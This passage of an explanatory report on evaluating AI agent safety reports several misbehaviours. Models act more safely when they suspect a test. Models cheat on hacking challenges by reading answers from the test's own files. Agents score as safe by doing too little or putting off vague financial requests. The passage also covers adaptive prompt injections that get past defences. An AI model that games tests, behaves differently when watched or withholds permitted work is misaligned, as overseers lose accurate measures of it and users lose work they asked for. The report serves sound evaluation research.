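Fixed attacks can make an agent look nearly immune. The researchers in Zorz's article also built an improved defence, and fixed attacks succeeded against it on less than 0.5% of attempts on AgentDojo. Attackers who rewrote their injections around 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers chose those 40 tasks for their known weakness. Even so, a developer who saw only the first figure would have missed most of the risk from a persistent attacker. Claude Code's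 auto mode likewise withstood a commissioned test but not a later independent one.

Models may behave better when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since obviously artificial hazards may also be easier to recognise. In one episode, the model noted that it was probably in a test and considered refusing to pour a liquid, but poured it anyway.

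Models are less likely to suspect they are being tested when the tests are more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. In simulated deployments, all three measures were within 2.6 times their levels in real use, while traditional safety tests produced much higher levels. A company that already runs an agent could therefore build its test scenarios from logged tasks.

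Automated judges miss failures. In a human-labelled sample, the single judge used by Nguyen and colleagues missed 24 of 60 runs in which an attack had influenced the agent. The sample included extra cases on which judges disagreed, so the usual miss rate is probably lower than 40%. A majority vote among three judges from different developers caught 95%. Missed failures also make it harder to distinguish between configurations. If a judge missed 40% of unsafe actions, true rates of 2% and 1% would appear as 1.2% and 0.6%, and telling them apart would take about 3,900 runs instead of 2,300.

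A judge model's output can describe a problem without affecting the test result. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed food-ordering agent. The automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects. The judge model's notes had often described such defects, but the pass/fail check didn't use its scores. A developer can detect this kind of fault by planting a few known failures and checking whether they appear in the final count.

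Testing errors can also make an agent look less safe than it is. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), the reported attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 62.8% to 0% after the researchers corrected test software that had failed to deliver some attacks and had scored runs wrongly.

A developer should also check whether successes were achieved without cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking challenges. On average, the models passed 41.5% but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The other passes relied on shortcuts, such as looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. Counting only solutions reached without cheating would raise the cost per success by about 59%. Kouremetis detected the cheating with a judge model and a program that searched for known signs of it, and a person settled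 the remaining disagreements.

An agent can score well on safety by doing too little. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending cap had cut its runs short. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but the agent often put off payments and other financial actions when the request was vague. The researchers used a prompt that told it to act without asking for clarification, so the test would measure its resistance to attack. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) likewise argues that phone-use agents should get no credit for safety when they do nothing useful at a risky moment.

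Configuration 5 completes slightly fewer tasks than configuration 6, so some of its apparent safety could come from runs that stopped before the risky step. The company should therefore record how many runs reach that step.

### Can the testing itself be cheaper?

Some attempts to make a test more efficient hardly affect its conclusions, while others change them or save nothing. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) gave three open models about 2,000 written questions and 2,000 questions about images, all designed to reveal social bias. They compared the full test, run at 16-bit precision and one question at a time, with versions meant to be more efficient.

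| Saving | Change in accuracy | Energy used, compared with the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Process more questions at once | At most 0.35 points | 0.22 to 1.15 times |
| Quantize to 8 bits | At most 0.75 points | 1.79 to 4.26 times |
| Quantize to 4 bits | From −7.05 to +1.10 points | 0.83 to 1.14 times |
| Use half the questions | From −0.32 to +1.28 points | About 0.5 times |
| Use about an eighth of the questions | Depended much more on which questions remained | About 0.13 times |

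Processing more questions at once was the least disruptive change, and it saved energy in five of six cases. Quantizing to 8 bits preserved the results but used more energy in every case. Quantizing to 4 bits changed the conclusions, and its worst effects were not visible in the average. Gemma's accuracy on the written questions fell by 14.4 points when the text contained enough information to answer, but barely changed when it did not. The two Qwen models showed the opposite pattern.

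These were single questions about bias, so the figures do not carry over directly to agents. For an agent, precision is one of the settings a developer can change, so testing a 4-bit copy of a model that will run at 16 bits would test the wrong configuration. Very small task sets are even riskier when failures are rare. An agent that acts unsafely in 1% of runs would be expected to do so only about three times in 290 runs, which is about an eighth of 2,300.

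A small first round is still useful for eliminating bad configurations. Telling 8% from 2% takes about 200 runs of each configuration, and telling 5% from 2% takes about 590. The company could run all eight configurations 600 times each for about $1,540, then run configurations 5 and 6 another 2,300 times each on new tasks for about $1,020. The total of about $2,560 is less than half the cost of the full test. However, the company would drop configurations 1 and 2 mainly because of their price, without learning precisely how safe they are.

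Developers can also leave out some combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested eight of the 16 combinations of four on-off components, chosen so that interactions between pairs would not distort the estimate for any single component. Testing half the combinations does not work as well with only three levers. In the inbox example, testing only four of the eight configurations could not separate the safeguard's effect from the interaction between effort and pinning, and that interaction was the most important finding.

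Choosing more revealing scenarios can further reduce the number of test runs needed. Kaur imagines a test that an unsafe model fails 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single pass on it is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 passes on prompts that the unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and the safe one 0.05%. For the inbox agent, such a scenario might combine a rule from early in the session, a compacted history and an impatient sender who wants an invoice forwarded. The company would still need its logs to estimate the overall risk from the result.
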